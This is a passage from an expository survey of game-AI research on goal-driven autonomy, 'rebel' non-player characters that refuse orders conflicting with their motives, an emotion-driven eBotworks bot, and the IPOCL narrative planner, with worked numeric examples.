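The flood is the closer match, so she goes to rescue the miller. In the explanation step of ordinary GDA, she would work out why the bridge is missing. Here she doesn't need to, because the height of the river distinguishes the two cases. If her cases recorded only the missing bridge, the two mismatches would be identical and she might go looking for bandits.

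In 2010, Muñoz-Avila's group tested a case-based GDA agent in a multi-agent game against a rule-based GDA agent and a replanning agent that could change its plans but not its goal. The case-based agent outperformed both. The replanning agent lacked both cases and the ability to change goals, so its defeat doesn't show which of the two mattered. The rule-based agent is a fairer comparison, though its performance depends on the quality of its hand-written rules. The test measured how well the agents played, not whether people found them believable.

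Someone also has to supply the cases. Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, in *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy*, point out that GDA agents need a great deal of knowledge about their world, including what counts as a discrepancy and how to resolve it. Their program LGDA (2011) learns this knowledge and stores it as cases, combining case-based reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. When LGDA needs a new goal, it tries to pick the one with the highest expected reward. On tasks from a complex video game, Jaidee and colleagues found evidence that LGDA can significantly outperform versions of itself with parts removed. This supports keeping those parts, but it doesn't show that learned cases are better than cases written by an expert.

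Reinforcement learning needs a prohibitive number of episodes to find a good strategy in some adversarial games, according to *Learning and Reusing Goal-Specific Policies for Goal-Driven Autonomy* (Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2012). In *Learning from Demonstration for Goal-Driven Autonomy*, the agent instead acquires its knowledge from demonstrations, using case-based reasoning and intent recognition.

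Cases can also be limited in how much of the world they describe. In *Case-Based Goal Selection Inspired by IBM's Watson*, Dannenhauer and Muñoz-Avila say that earlier GDA agents for strategy games had to use very compact descriptions of the game. They adapted the scoring methods of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, so that an agent could use everything in the game state to select a goal. The knight would need some of that detail too, because a purse on an altar and a purse in a bandit's camp look the same in a description that leaves out the owner.

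Even with a perfect description, LGDA wouldn't make her honest. If the reward is gold, she could learn to look for it on altars.

### Compliant agents and rebel agents

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) say in *R-HTN* that the 2014 proposal came from digital games, where non-player characters needed to respond more sensibly to a player's commands. In their example, a player tells a lawful good character to get an item by stealing it. A compliant agent, the 2014 term for one that attempts any task the user assigns without considering anything else, would steal the item.

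The workshop paper *Case-based Local and Global Percept Processing for Rebel Agents* (Coman, Gillespie and Muñoz-Avila, 2015) defines a rebel agent as a motivated, goal-reasoning agent that can refuse a goal, a plan or part of a plan assigned by a human user or another agent. The refusal has to result from a conflict with the agent's own motivation, so a character who ignores an order at random doesn't qualify. Since the agent can refuse part of a plan, the knight could agree to collect a parcel from the shrine but refuse to lie to the priest on the way in.

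A motivation discrepancy is an incongruity between a character's motivation and the goal or course of action assigned to it. When one occurs, the agent may generate a new goal that protects its motivation, depending on how intense it perceives the incongruity to be. A knight who mildly dislikes an order can therefore still carry it out.

The new goal connects the proposal to GDA. An agent that only detected the conflict would refuse the order but have nothing else to do, like the knight standing in the doorway. In their later program, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo prefer that the agent look for another plan for the same goal instead.

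Muñoz-Avila and colleagues explain that in the 2014 design, a drama manager assesses whether the user's command conflicts with the character's motives. This is an unusual job for a drama manager. Riedl and Stern's Story Director checked that characters didn't interfere with the plot, whereas Coman and Muñoz-Avila's drama manager checks the order on the character's behalf. The agent also compares the results of planning with its motives, which matters when the order sounds harmless. For example, a lawful good knight told to "get some money" has no reason to object until the planner suggests taking it from the altar.

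*The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017) suggests instead that an AI actor could rebel against its drama manager, just as a human actor might argue with a director about a character's development. This arrangement fits badly with the earlier one if the same drama manager both checks for conflicts and delivers the plot. If the plot requires the theft, overlooking the knight's objection would help the drama manager deliver that plot, and if it overlooks enough of her objections, she becomes another Hassan. Keeping the check in the knight's own software would avoid this, but the author would then need a plot that still works if she refuses.

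### Why the conflict can come before any surprise

The difference between the two kinds of discrepancy is easier to see in symbols. The notation here is only an illustration and not Coman and Muñoz-Avila's own. In ordinary GDA, a discrepancy exists after action i if

oᵢ does not fit χᵢ

where oᵢ is the state the agent observes and χᵢ is what it expected. For a motivation discrepancy, let g be the assigned goal, π the plan for it and m one of the character's motives. A discrepancy exists if

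conflict(m, g, π) > 0

This second expression contains no observation, so the agent can evaluate it as soon as it has an order and a plan, before taking the first step. If the order itself mentions stealing, the agent doesn't need the plan.

Adding honesty to the knight's expectations wouldn't help much, since expectations come from the plan. A designer would have to give her both a plan to steal and an expectation that she won't have stolen. She would detect the mismatch only after taking the money.

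The two kinds of discrepancy can also occur independently. Suppose a rogue gets to the altar first. The knight expects a purse there but finds the altar empty, which is an ordinary discrepancy. GDA might then give her the goal of catching the rogue and taking the money from him. Her goal would change, but she would still be as determined to rob the pilgrims as before.

In principle, her software could compare her motives with several things at different times:

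| Comparison | Earliest moment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed state with expected state | After an action | The bridge is missing |
| Order with motive | When the order arrives | The player tells her to steal the purse |
| Plan with motive | When the plan is ready | The player asks for money, and the planner finds the purse |
| Observed state with motive | While the plan runs | The player asks her to collect a purse, and she finds that it is an offering |

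If the knight checks early, she can refuse before walking to the altar, but she can judge only what the order and plan contain at that point. A late check catches facts that nobody knew when the player gave the order, but by then she may have done something she can't undo. Aha and Coman list as an open question whether an agent should rebel because of the present state of the world or a future state it predicts. They add that the prediction could be purely rational or could involve emotions such as hope and fear.

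### The order to steal, step by step

Suppose the party is hungry and the player tells the knight to bring her the purse from the altar. The planner returns a plan, but ordinary GDA has nothing to check yet because the knight hasn't moved. The numbers that follow, and how they are combined, are invented for this example.

The knight has three motives that matter here, each with a strength from 0 to 10. For each motive, the designer has also scored the effect of the planned action from −1 (a flat violation) to 1 (exactly what the motive calls for). Walking has no effect on any of them. Taking the purse does:

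| Motive | Strength | Effect of taking the purse | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 9 | −0.8 | 7.2 |
| Care for people in need | 8 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| Loyalty to the party | 5 | 0.6 | −3.0 |

The conflict is the strength times the effect with the sign reversed, so a negative figure means that the motive favours the order. Adding the three figures gives the intensity:

I = 7.2 + 4.0 − 3.0 = 8.2

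The rebellion threshold is the intensity at which the knight stops following the order. In a line of sample code by Aha and Coman, an agent rebels when its discontent is greater than 5. With that threshold, the knight refuses before taking a step.

The software can use the same table to explain her objection. Honesty contributes most to the conflict, and taking the purse is the action responsible, so she can say that the money belongs to the pilgrims. If the software passed on only the total of 8.2, she could object but couldn't tell the player why.

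She now needs a new goal. In ordinary case-based GDA she would look for an earlier mismatch between the world and her expectations. Here she looks for an earlier conflict between an order and her motives. Suppose she remembers two. A former commander once told her to snatch a loaf from a widow's stall, and she bought it instead. He also told her to burn a farmer's barn, and she warned the farmer. She compares both episodes with today's order, using the weighted average described earlier:

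| Feature | Weight | Today | Widow's loaf | Local similarity | Farmer's barn | Local similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive most at risk | 4 | honesty | honesty | 1 | care | 0 |
| Who would suffer | 3 | people in need | people in need | 1 | people in need | 1 |
| Intensity | 3 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 0.9 |

The loaf scores (4 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.94, and the barn scores (4 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.57, so she reuses the solution from the widow's stall, which was to pay for what the party needed. But she gave her last coins to a beggar an hour ago, so she revises the solution and offers to chop wood at the inn for supper.

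This works only if she knows that the money was for supper. The order was for a purse, and a planner can't infer from that what the player wanted it for. Without this information, she could still learn from the loaf to pay, but she wouldn't know what to pay for.

The new plan goes through the same check as the old one. Chopping wood doesn't affect her honesty or anyone in need, and it serves her loyalty with an effect of 0.4. Its intensity is −(5 × 0.4) = −2, well below the threshold, so she can start work.

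When the knight postponed the lantern to rescue the miller, it made sense to keep the lantern on her list of goals. If the theft also stays on the list, she may return to the altar after supper and commit it. The software has to either delete the refused goal or repeat the motive check whenever she takes up an old one. Finally, she stores the episode, including the woodpile, for the next time somebody asks her to steal.

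If the barn had been the better match, the knight's new goal would have been to warn the pilgrims about her own party. That goal would protect her motives at least as well as chopping wood does, but the game would go very differently for the player. A rebel agent's new goal must, by definition, safeguard the agent's motivation, but it need not help whoever gave the order. Much of the knight's character would therefore depend on the episodes in her memory.

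### Who writes the motives

In the example, a designer has to specify that taking a purse from an altar has an effect of −0.8 on honesty. The words "lawful good" don't supply that figure, so someone has to write down which actions conflict with which motives, and under what circumstances. Jaidee and colleagues wanted to remove this kind of work from GDA, but it is harder to avoid here. LGDA can learn useful goals because a game rewards an agent for playing well, but few games reward an agent for leaving a purse alone.

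Coman and colleagues suggested that users could supply part of the character's motivation by telling it how to feel about what it sees. This saves the designer a lot of work, but it also raises the question of who can change a motive, because the same user may later give the orders. A player who could reduce the knight's honesty from 9 to 1 would lower the conflict over honesty to 0.8 and the total to 1.8, without having to argue with the knight at the altar.

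In 2015 they added that their earlier work had assumed a model of motivation designed for believability, but that other models could also work. The general definition therefore doesn't specify whether to use traits, needs or values. This makes it easy to apply to different games, and it leaves most of the psychology to whoever builds the character.

### How strong a conflict has to be

Coman and Muñoz-Avila make the response depend on perceived intensity, which could be calculated in several ways. One is the sum used in the example, another is to count only the strongest objection, and a third is to add up the objections and ignore anything in favour of the order. For the purse, these methods give 8.2, 7.2 and 11.2, all above the threshold, so the choice of method makes no difference.

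Now suppose the player orders her to take an apple from the shrine's orchard, with effects of −0.4 on honesty, −0.2 on care and 0.6 on loyalty. The strongest objection is 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, and the objections together come to 3.6 + 1.6 = 5.2. Subtracting the 3.0 for loyalty leaves 2.2. She refuses if the software only adds up the objections, but obeys under the other two methods. Her motives are the same in each case, so how strict she is depends on a formula the player never sees.

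Aha and Coman didn't settle on a threshold either. Their line of sample code illustrates a question, and they also ask whether some events should trigger rebellion immediately or whether an agent should first check a set of conditions. Briggs and Scheutz had already proposed such conditions for robots in 2015. A robot could refuse a task because it had no obligation to do it, because of the task's priority or timing, or because the task wasn't permissible. A robot that refuses in this way can name the condition that failed, whereas nobody can understand a total of 8.2 without seeing the table it came from.

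Aha and Coman also separate motivating factors, which provide the drive to rebel, from supporting factors, which influence whether and how a character rebels. One supporting factor, taken from research on human protest, is efficacy, the expectation that rebelling will have the desired effect. Suppose the party's rogue will take the purse if the knight won't. The knight's honesty still gives her a reason to refuse, but refusing no longer protects the pilgrims. If she gave efficacy much weight, she might decide that objecting was pointless, though many players would find her more believable if she refused anyway.

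### When motives disagree with each other

A lawful good character has at least two motives, and they will eventually conflict. Breaking open the locked medicine chest from the beginning has an effect of −0.8 on the knight's honesty and 1 on her care for people in need, because a child will die without the medicine. The order conflicts with honesty by 7.2 and serves care by 8. If her software considers only the conflicts, 7.2 exceeds the threshold of 5, and she refuses to save the child. This method turns her honesty motive back into a flat ban on taking other people's property.

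If the software subtracts what favours the order, the total is 7.2 − 8 = −0.8 before loyalty is counted, and she breaks the chest open. But the same subtraction lets any motive outweigh any other. Suppose the knight has a loyalty of 10 and taking the purse serves it completely, with an effect of 1. The intensity falls to 7.2 + 4.0 − 10 = 1.2, and she robs the pilgrims for her friends. This makes her a little like the rogues in *Majesty*, except that the player motivates her with friendship instead of money.

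A designer could rank the motives so that care, but not loyalty, can override honesty. The definition of a motivation discrepancy doesn't include a ranking, and the problem was still open in 2026, when Muñoz-Avila and colleagues described a program whose agent handles an order that breaks several standing rules by picking one of those rules arbitrarily and responding to that. Mitchell uses defeasible logic, in which a stronger reason can defeat a conclusion drawn from a weaker one. This seems a natural way to let the need to save a dying child override a rule against theft. He has implemented his architecture for characters trying to achieve goals, but his work on how personality leads a character to form goals is still exploratory.

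### Refusals without a clash of motives

Aha and Coman describe the earlier definition of a rebel agent as belonging to a limited context, and they widen it. Their rebel agent can object to or reject assigned goals and courses of action, and can also challenge the general attitudes or behaviour of other agents. Rebellion includes reluctance and protest as well as outright refusal. When the knight refuses the order to steal, they would call it non-compliance, because she is responding to a request about her own behaviour. If she also tells the rogue to put the purse back, without being asked to do anything, she is rebelling proactively against someone else's behaviour.

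The wider version also includes disagreements about facts. According to Aha and Coman, a rebellion usually stems from a difference in the information available to the two sides. They count an agent's own motivation as such information, since the other side may not have access to it. Coman and colleagues had already mentioned agents that refuse a human collaborator's command because they know something the human doesn't.

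For a story character, it matters which kind of information is missing. Suppose the knight won't cross a bridge because she has noticed that the planks are rotten. Once she explains, the player will probably withdraw the order, since neither of them wants her to drown. But when she explains that the money belongs to the pilgrims, the player may already know that and still want it. Her explanation doesn't end the disagreement because they disagree about what to do, and the player then finds out how firmly the knight holds her motive.

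In the next stage, which Aha and Coman call post-rebellion, the agent responds to the other side's reaction. It can repeat its objection or drop it, and it may have to repair the relationship. They cite experiments by Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz in which a robot's objections to a task became increasingly intense. By contrast, if the player gives the knight the same order ten times, the intensity is 8.2 every time, and she could offer to chop wood ten times in the same words. For her to lose patience, a designer would have to make the repetition part of the situation, perhaps as a feature of her cases.

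### What remained to build

A year after the Cork workshop, Coman and colleagues were still developing the conceptual framework and implementing a prototype. They had chosen eBotworks, a simulation platform whose tasks until then had mostly involved finding paths and avoiding obstacles, and had never involved believable characters. Aha and Coman wrote in 2017 that they knew of no general formal framework for rebellion by AI agents.

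The 2010 comparison and LGDA's tests concern agents that change goals to do better in a game. They don't show whether an agent with motives would refuse the right orders, or whether a player would see a refusal as the character's own decision. To find out, researchers would have to show players a compliant knight and a rebellious one, both ordered to steal. A third knight who refuses at random would also help, since players might enjoy a character who refuses orders whether or not honesty is the reason.

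## The eBotworks design: refusal triggered by emotional memory

In 2015, Coman and Muñoz-Avila worked with Kellen Gillespie of the Knexus Research Corporation to design a rebel agent for eBotworks. eBotworks is a platform for testing software agents, or bots, that move around a simulated world and communicate with people and each other. A user types "Go here" and clicks on the map, and the bot goes there. The researchers wanted a bot that might abandon the trip because something along the way had brought back a bad memory.

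They described the design in two workshop papers. The first, *Believable Emotion-Influenced Perception*, is in a collection of papers by Aha and others from a meeting in Atlanta that May. The second, *Case-based Local and Global Percept Processing for Rebel Agents* (pages 23 to 32 of the proceedings edited by Kendall-Morwick), repeats three scenarios from the first and adds a way to store and compare the bot's memories. The prototype was unfinished and the scenarios were still plans, so neither paper reports a player study or performance results.

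### A memory with a feeling attached

The knight's honesty was a number, 9 out of 10. The bot's motive is a collection of remembered scenes. Coman and colleagues store each one as a case with two parts:

case = (percept, emotion)

The percept is what the bot perceived at the time, which might be a whole scene, a set of objects on a table or a single object. The emotion can be as simple as joy or a mixture of several emotions at different strengths. The first version covers only things the bot can see, although smells and tastes also bring back memories in people.

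In the earlier case-based agents, a mismatch case supplied the agent's next goal, but a case in eBotworks supplies only a feeling, which changes the bot's mood. If the mood gets bad enough to reach the rebellion threshold, the bot rebels.

The object in a memory need not have caused the emotion. Coman and colleagues give the example of a cup on a nearby table during a severe argument. A character who later left a room because of a cup would baffle anyone who hadn't seen the argument. The researchers therefore wanted the bot to display messages about its mood and the objects it was focusing on.

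### Remembering by place

A stored memory needs a cue, such as a smell, to revive it. Psychologists call this process "ecphory." In location ecphory, the cue is a place.

Gomes, Martinho and Paiva (2011), in *I've Been Here Before! Location and Appraisal in Memory Retrieval*, explain the idea with a woman who passes the garden where she had her first kiss. The scent of the flowers, the view of the mountains and the crunch of the ground all remind her of it. Few game characters can sense that much, but most of them know roughly where they are. The software therefore revives a memory when

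distance from the character to the remembered event < d

and at least 20 seconds have passed since the memory was formed or last came back. The designer chooses d, and can change the 20 seconds too. Without the delay, a character standing in the garden would remember the kiss again at every step of the simulation.

This shortcut works as long as the place stays much the same. If a parking lot replaced the garden, the woman would have little to remind her of the kiss, but a character who relied on coordinates would still remember it there.

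Gomes and colleagues used this method in a game about creatures called meemos, in which the player controls a captain who commands a group of minions. In one scene, a meemo sees its friend fall into a trap and die. When it passes the trap again, the software re-evaluates the death and generates a weaker version of the emotion. Suppose the death scores −4 for the survivor's own goals and −8 for its friend's. The formula for pity averages the sizes of the two scores, which gives (4 + 8) / 2 = 6. If memories have half the force of new events, the recalled pity starts at 3. The software then subtracts the meemo's resistance to pity, say 1, and adjusts the result for its mood.

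The minions also choose paths that avoid places where bad things have happened to them. Here, memory affects the route a minion takes rather than whether it obeys.

Gomes and colleagues showed videos of the trap scene to 96 people. In one version, the surviving meemo looked sad when it returned to the tunnel, and in another it showed no emotion. Viewers gave the sad meemo significantly higher scores for coherence, awareness, understandable behaviour and change with experience. This is encouraging for eBotworks, but the participants watched one short story and never gave an order.

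In a third version, which represented a character that expresses emotions at random, the survivor looked happy as it passed the trap. The sad meemo scored significantly higher than the happy one for coherence, but not for the other three qualities. Gomes and colleagues suggest that the story had so little detail that viewers could interpret it in many ways. Some viewers explained the happy meemo's expression by calling it "mean" or even "sadistic", so viewers could probably find a motive for a random refusal too.

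### From coordinates to scenes

Coman and colleagues planned to start with map coordinates and later compare the scenes themselves. With coordinates alone, a bot that had crashed beside an orange box would get upset at that spot even after someone removed the box, but would not react to the same box elsewhere.

The eBotworks design stores scenes using an idea from the psychologist David Navon, who in 1977 described a visual scene as a network of smaller scenes. The network runs from global scenes at the top to local ones at the bottom. For example, the top level might be a driving course lined with traffic cones, followed by a row of cones, a single cone, and then the cone's colour.

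Programmers use a similar structure to organise types of object, but each type inherits information from the one above it. A cone defined as a kind of road marker, for example, inherits everything true of road markers. In a scene, the top level instead includes everything below it, because the complete course consists of its cones and their details. A bot that looks at the course only briefly may not perceive the cones' colour.

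Comparing two scenes is harder than comparing two river heights, because the bot may remember a single box and now be facing a yard full of equipment with a box in one corner. Coman and colleagues proposed adapting similarity measures that Bergmann and Stahl published in 1998, which can compare objects at different levels of a hierarchy. They admit that their problem is more difficult, since the two scenes may have entirely different hierarchies. How the bot looks at a scene would determine which level it compares.

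They also suggest treating a scene as a collection of objects and ignoring where each one stands. But their own example, a driving course, depends on how its cones are arranged. If positions are ignored, the same cones stacked on a lorry would match the course just as well.

Matching by appearance also lets a memory affect the bot in new places. A crash stored by its coordinates can upset the bot only where it happened, but if the bot stores the colour of the box, any street with roadworks might trigger the memory.

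### How mood changes what the bot notices

An ordinary eBotworks bot's perception is complete and objective. Coman and colleagues wanted to filter it through the bot's mood. Baillie-de Byl (2003), in *Emotional influences on perception in artificial agents*, had already proposed a model in which an agent's emotions filter what it senses.

The eBotworks filter has two settings. With global-first perception, the bot starts with the overall scene and works down to the details. With local-first perception, it starts with a detail, which may interfere with its view of the whole. The bot normally uses global-first perception and continues to do so in a good mood, but a bad mood makes it focus on details. Those details may match another unhappy memory, which worsens its mood further.

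The psychology that Coman and colleagues cite supports parts of this loop. Navon believed that perception always moves from overall structure to detail. More recent research treats this as a common tendency with exceptions. Researchers have linked a preference for detail to obsessive-compulsive personality disorder and autism, and have also found it in certain cultures. A designer could use these differences to decide whether each character usually notices the whole scene or its details first.

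Researchers have also argued that happiness encourages global-first perception, and that stress and sadness make local-first perception more likely. Coman and colleagues add that strong motivation can cause local-first perception, citing a study by Gable and Harmon-Jones of positive feelings in people motivated to get something. A bot eager to reach a prize should therefore notice details first even when happy, but the rule in the scenarios would make it look at the whole scene first.

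The evidence therefore supports a tendency, not an effect that occurs whenever someone is sad. Coman and colleagues also cite no evidence that people who focus on details are more likely to refuse orders, so that link is their own design choice. They say they want believable behaviour without a complex model of cognition. For that purpose, the loop's accuracy matters less than whether a player can follow it, which nobody had tested.

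### The box and the cones

All three scenarios use the same map. A user orders the bot to go to a target. On the way, the bot sees a box and then a driving course lined with traffic cones. The bot enjoys driving through such courses.

In the first scenario, the bot has no memories connected with the box, so its mood stays neutral. It then sees the course as a whole, becomes slightly happier and drives on. In the second, the box has pleasant associations, so the bot is already in a good mood when it reaches the cones. It again sees the course as a whole and continues.

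In the third, the box has unhappy associations and puts the bot in a bad mood. When the bot gets to the cones, it largely ignores the course and focuses on their colour, which is similar to the box's and reminds it of something sad, such as a collision. Its mood worsens to the rebellion threshold, and it rebels.

Coman and colleagues give no numbers for any of this, so the following values and formula are invented. Mood runs from −10 to 10 and starts at 0, and the bot rebels at −6 or below. A memory comes back only if its similarity to what the bot is looking at is at least 0.6. It then changes the bot's mood by

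similarity × emotional value

The memory of driving through cones has a value of 3. The box has a pleasant memory worth 4 in the second scenario, and in the third a memory of a collision beside it, worth −4. The box matches its own memory perfectly, with a similarity of 1. The cones are orange, like the box, while the cones in the happy memory were yellow:

| What the bot compares | Similarity to the happy drive | Similarity to the collision |
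|---|---|---|
| The whole scene | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The colour of the objects | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A bot that looks at the whole scene remembers the happy drive, and its mood rises by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. One that looks at the colour remembers the collision, and its mood falls by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

| Memory of the box | Mood after the box | What the bot notices next | Mood after the cones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
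| None | 0 | The whole course | 2.7 | Drives on |
| Pleasant | 4 | The whole course | 6.7 | Drives on |
| Collision | −4 | The colour of the cones | −7.2 | Rebels |

The unhappy memory of the box isn't enough to make the bot rebel, because a mood of −4 is still above the threshold. If the bot had then looked at the whole course, the cones would have raised its mood to −1.3. The cones push it into rebellion only because its bad mood has changed what it notices.

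The scenario ends when the bot rebels, without specifying a new goal for it. The bot might turn back or look for a road without cones. If it found one, it could still reach the target, and the user would have little reason to object.

The conflict also differs from the one at the shrine, where the knight objected to the theft the player had ordered. The bot's objection comes from what it sees on the road, not from its destination. With these numbers, its mood alone determines whether it rebels, so at −7.2 it would also refuse an order to drive away from the cones. To prevent this, the software would have to check whether the order leads towards the thing that upsets the bot.

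### Feelings installed by chat

The bot needs emotional memories. Coman and colleagues say that a truly human-like agent would generate its own emotions from a personality and general rules about how people react. To avoid building these, they proposed letting users tell the bot how to feel through the chat window they also use for orders.

If a bot is facing a scene with a box in it, the user can type "sad", and the bot stores a snapshot of the scene with that emotion. To attach the sadness to the box alone, the user clicks on the box before typing. The bot can then become sad immediately and start focusing on details.

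Over time, the bot acquires what Coman and colleagues call "emotional baggage" from the user's personality or from a role the user has chosen to play. A studio could get a range of characters from different users without writing a personality for each one. Users could make some bots more impressionable than others. Coman and colleagues suggest that users might later label a scene by its meaning, such as a quarrel, so that the bot could connect quarrels with stress wherever they happened.

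Users supply the bot's feelings, so the bot in the third scenario may never have had a collision. It may be avoiding the cones because a user once clicked on a box and told the bot to be sad.

Suppose that on Monday Ana teaches the bot to be sad about the box. On Tuesday Ben, who doesn't know this, sends the bot to the target, and it rebels at the cones. The bot's motive for refusing came from Ana, but to Ben it looks like a character with feelings of its own. Ana could have taught it the sadness to keep other users off that road, in which case the bot is in effect obeying her when it rebels against Ben. Her order doesn't look like an order, because it has become part of the bot's character.

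Ana and Ben can also be the same person. A player who gives the bot a sad memory and later has an order refused because of it might be delighted that the character remembered. But a player who finds the refusal inconvenient can use the same chat window to get around it. After the bot passes the box and its mood drops to −4, the player could click on a lamp post and type "happy". If this raises its mood by 5, the bot reaches the cones with a mood of 1, sees the whole course and ends up at 3.7, even though the player has given it no reason to change its mind about the collision.

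Coman and colleagues don't specify who may add or change an emotion, or when. A game could accept emotions only before the story begins and only orders afterward. It could also let a character's maker write memories that other players can't alter. A user would still supply the motive under either rule, but the rule would stop someone from rewriting it in the middle of an argument.

### A lasting memory and a passing mood

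An emotional memory lasts long enough to count as a motive. The bot remembers the collision whatever the user tells it to do, and a bot without that memory would drive on. The design goes further than stress in *Darkest Dungeon* because what upsets the character depends on its own past.

The refusal is much less stable than the memory. If the bot with the collision memory passes the cones before the box, its mood starts at neutral and rises to 2.7 when it sees the whole course. The box then lowers its mood to −1.3, and the bot continues to the target. Its memories, the command and the two things on the road are the same as before, so it obeys only because it sees those things in the opposite sequence.

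A longer road could have the same effect. In the meemo game, moods fade with time. If the bot's mood recovers from −4 to −2 between the box and the cones, the bot still notices the cones' colour, but its mood drops only to −5.2 and it doesn't rebel.

The bot's memory of the collision is more like a fear than a principle, and it makes sense for a fear to vary with mood. Someone in a bad mood may refuse a request she would otherwise accept, and an audience can find her convincing. But the lawful good knight should refuse to rob the shrine whatever her mood. If a long enough journey there made her willing to rob it, players would conclude that she had never been honest.

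Francis, Mehta and Ram, in *Emotional Memory and Adaptive Personalities*, write that a believable agent meant for long-term interaction must adapt to people while keeping a consistent personality. A designer would have to add that consistency to eBotworks. Shvo, Buhmann and Kapadia, in *Towards Modeling the Interplay of Personality, Motivation, Emotion, and Mood*, represent personality, motivation, emotion and mood as separate components that influence one another. A designer could then make whether the knight refuses depend on her honesty, and how politely she refuses depend on her mood.

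A smaller fix would use the meemos' resistance to particular emotions, which Gomes and colleagues set separately for each character and suggest using to model personality. If the bot with the collision memory has a resistance of 2 to sadness, the box lowers its mood by 2 instead of 4, and the cones lower it by 1.2 instead of 3.2. Its mood falls only to −3.2, so it drives on. A designer could make one bot calm and another nervous, and users who typed "sad" would get different results from each. The trait would last, but it would only change how sensitive the bot is to its surroundings, without giving it an opinion about the order.

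Recalling an emotional memory can also change it. Gomes, Paiva and Martinho (2011) modelled two ways this happens. In a downward spiral, a depressed individual who keeps recalling bad memories feels them more strongly each time. In habituation, recalling them in a context that seems safe weakens them. A downward spiral would be a danger for the eBotworks loop because every orange object could make the bot more sensitive to the next, until it refused to go anywhere.

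Habituation would let a user gradually overcome the bot's refusal. Suppose one uneventful trip past the box, on a road without cones, reduces the collision memory from −4 to −3. On the next trip, the box lowers the bot's mood by 3 and the cones' colour lowers it by another 2.4. At −5.4, the bot is still unhappy but follows the order.

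## Planned stories in which characters betray, take revenge or seek justice

Many story planners start from the author's ending, unlike the eBotworks bot, which carries its memories into every trip whatever the user wants from it. The planners find actions that lead to the ending, then look for reasons why the characters might perform them. Researchers have used this approach to plan stories in which a character betrays an ally or takes revenge.

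### Why an ordinary planner makes characters collude

Riedl and Young (2010), in *Narrative Planning*, explain the difficulty with a king, a knight and a princess. The author wants a story that ends with the king dead and the princess locked in a tower. An ordinary planner might return this:

1. The princess kills the king.
2. The princess locks herself in the tower.

Both actions are possible and together they produce the ending, so the planner has solved its problem. But a reader will wonder why the princess did either. The characters seem to be colluding to bring about an ending that none of them has any reason to want.

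A designer could forbid princesses from killing kings, but that would also rule out a story in which the king attacks her and she defends herself. Making the planner favour plans that look motivated would help, though it might still find a short, senseless plan first. In Riedl and Young's better version, the princess and the knight fall in love, the king proposes to her, she refuses, he locks her in the tower, and the knight kills him. The ending is the same, but the refusal explains the king's anger, and the love affair explains both the refusal and the killing.

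Riedl and Young separate the author's goal, which is how the story should end, from the goals that characters appear to pursue. The king, for example, never wants to die, and he wants to punish the princess only after she turns him down.

### A reason for every action

Their planner, IPOCL, accepts a plan only if the characters have reasons for what they do. Accidents, involuntary reactions and forces of nature are exempt. Every other action must belong to a frame of commitment, which can be written as

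⟨S′, P, a, g, f⟩

where P is the whole plan, a is a character, g is one of her goals, S′ is the set of actions she performs to achieve it, and f is the last of those actions, which makes g true. Each frame also needs a motivating step, an earlier event that gives her the goal, although the author can instead give it to her at the start of the story.

A plan is complete when it meets three conditions:

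1. Something earlier in the story makes each action possible.
2. No action undoes a condition that a later action needs.
3. Every action that needs a reason belongs to at least one frame of commitment.

An ordinary planner of the same type checks only the first two. The princess's murder of the king passes both checks but belongs to no frame, so IPOCL would have to find a reason for her to kill him or look for another plan.

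Riedl and Young work through a small plot in which the author wants the President of the United States to end up corrupt. The planner, IPOCL, builds the plot backwards from that ending. A bribe would corrupt the President, so IPOCL adds one, paid by a villain. It then picks one of the bribe's several effects, control over the President, as the villain's reason for paying, and the villain has had this goal since the story began.

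But the villain has no money, so the planner makes the hero give him some. Now the hero needs a reason. The planner decides that he wants the villain to have the money, which is an odd thing for a hero to want, and adds an earlier scene in which the villain coerces him. The coercion needs a reason too, and since it helps to pay for the bribe, it joins the villain's existing frame. In the order in which the audience sees it, the story is:

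| Action | Who acts | Goal behind it | Where the goal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce the hero | Villain | Control the President | He has it from the start |
| Hand over the money | Hero | The villain has the money | The coercion |
| Bribe the President | Villain | Control the President | He has it from the start |

The villain's frame contains the first and third actions and ends with the bribe. No character has to want a corrupt President as an end in itself.

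The hero has a goal but hardly a motive. The planner gave him the goal because somebody had to hand over the money.

### What readers made of the reasons

Riedl and Young tested whether IPOCL's stories help readers understand why characters act. They gave IPOCL and an ordinary planner the same world, based loosely on *Aladdin*, and the same ending, in which King Jafar has married Jasmine and a genie is dead.

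In the ordinary planner's story, the knight Aladdin kills a dragon, takes its magic lamp and gives it to Jafar, though nobody has asked him to. Later he kills the genie for no stated reason. IPOCL's story contains the same events and adds others that explain them. Jafar falls in love with Jasmine and orders Aladdin, who is "loyal to the death", to fetch the lamp. Aladdin kills the genie because it frightens him.

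Thirty-two computer science undergraduates each read one of the two stories, then rated possible answers to "why" questions from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). For example, one possible answer to why Aladdin slew the dragon was that Jafar had ordered him to get the lamp. QUEST, a psychological model of how people answer questions about stories, predicted which answers readers would find good or poor. If a story makes its characters' reasons clear, readers' ratings should match these predictions more closely, with higher ratings for the good answers and lower ratings for the poor ones.

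| | Ordinary planner | IPOCL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of good answers | 2.99 | 3.20 | below 0.0585 |
| Mean rating of poor answers | 1.30 | 1.19 | below 0.05 |

Both differences are in the direction Riedl and Young expected, but they are small, and the first just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. IPOCL's story was also longer, with 82 question-and-answer pairs compared with 52 for the other story. Its text sometimes stated a character's goal outright, such as Jafar's wish to marry Jasmine. Riedl and Young think the results would have been the same without those statements, since people are good at inferring intentions, but they didn't test a version without them.

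The study gives modest support to the idea that events which give characters goals help readers follow what the characters do. It didn't measure whether readers believed in the characters more. Riedl and Young also noticed that readers tended to accept a reason for an action if nothing in the story contradicted it. Like the viewers of the smiling meemo, readers could supply a character's motive themselves.

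### Spoiling the player's plan

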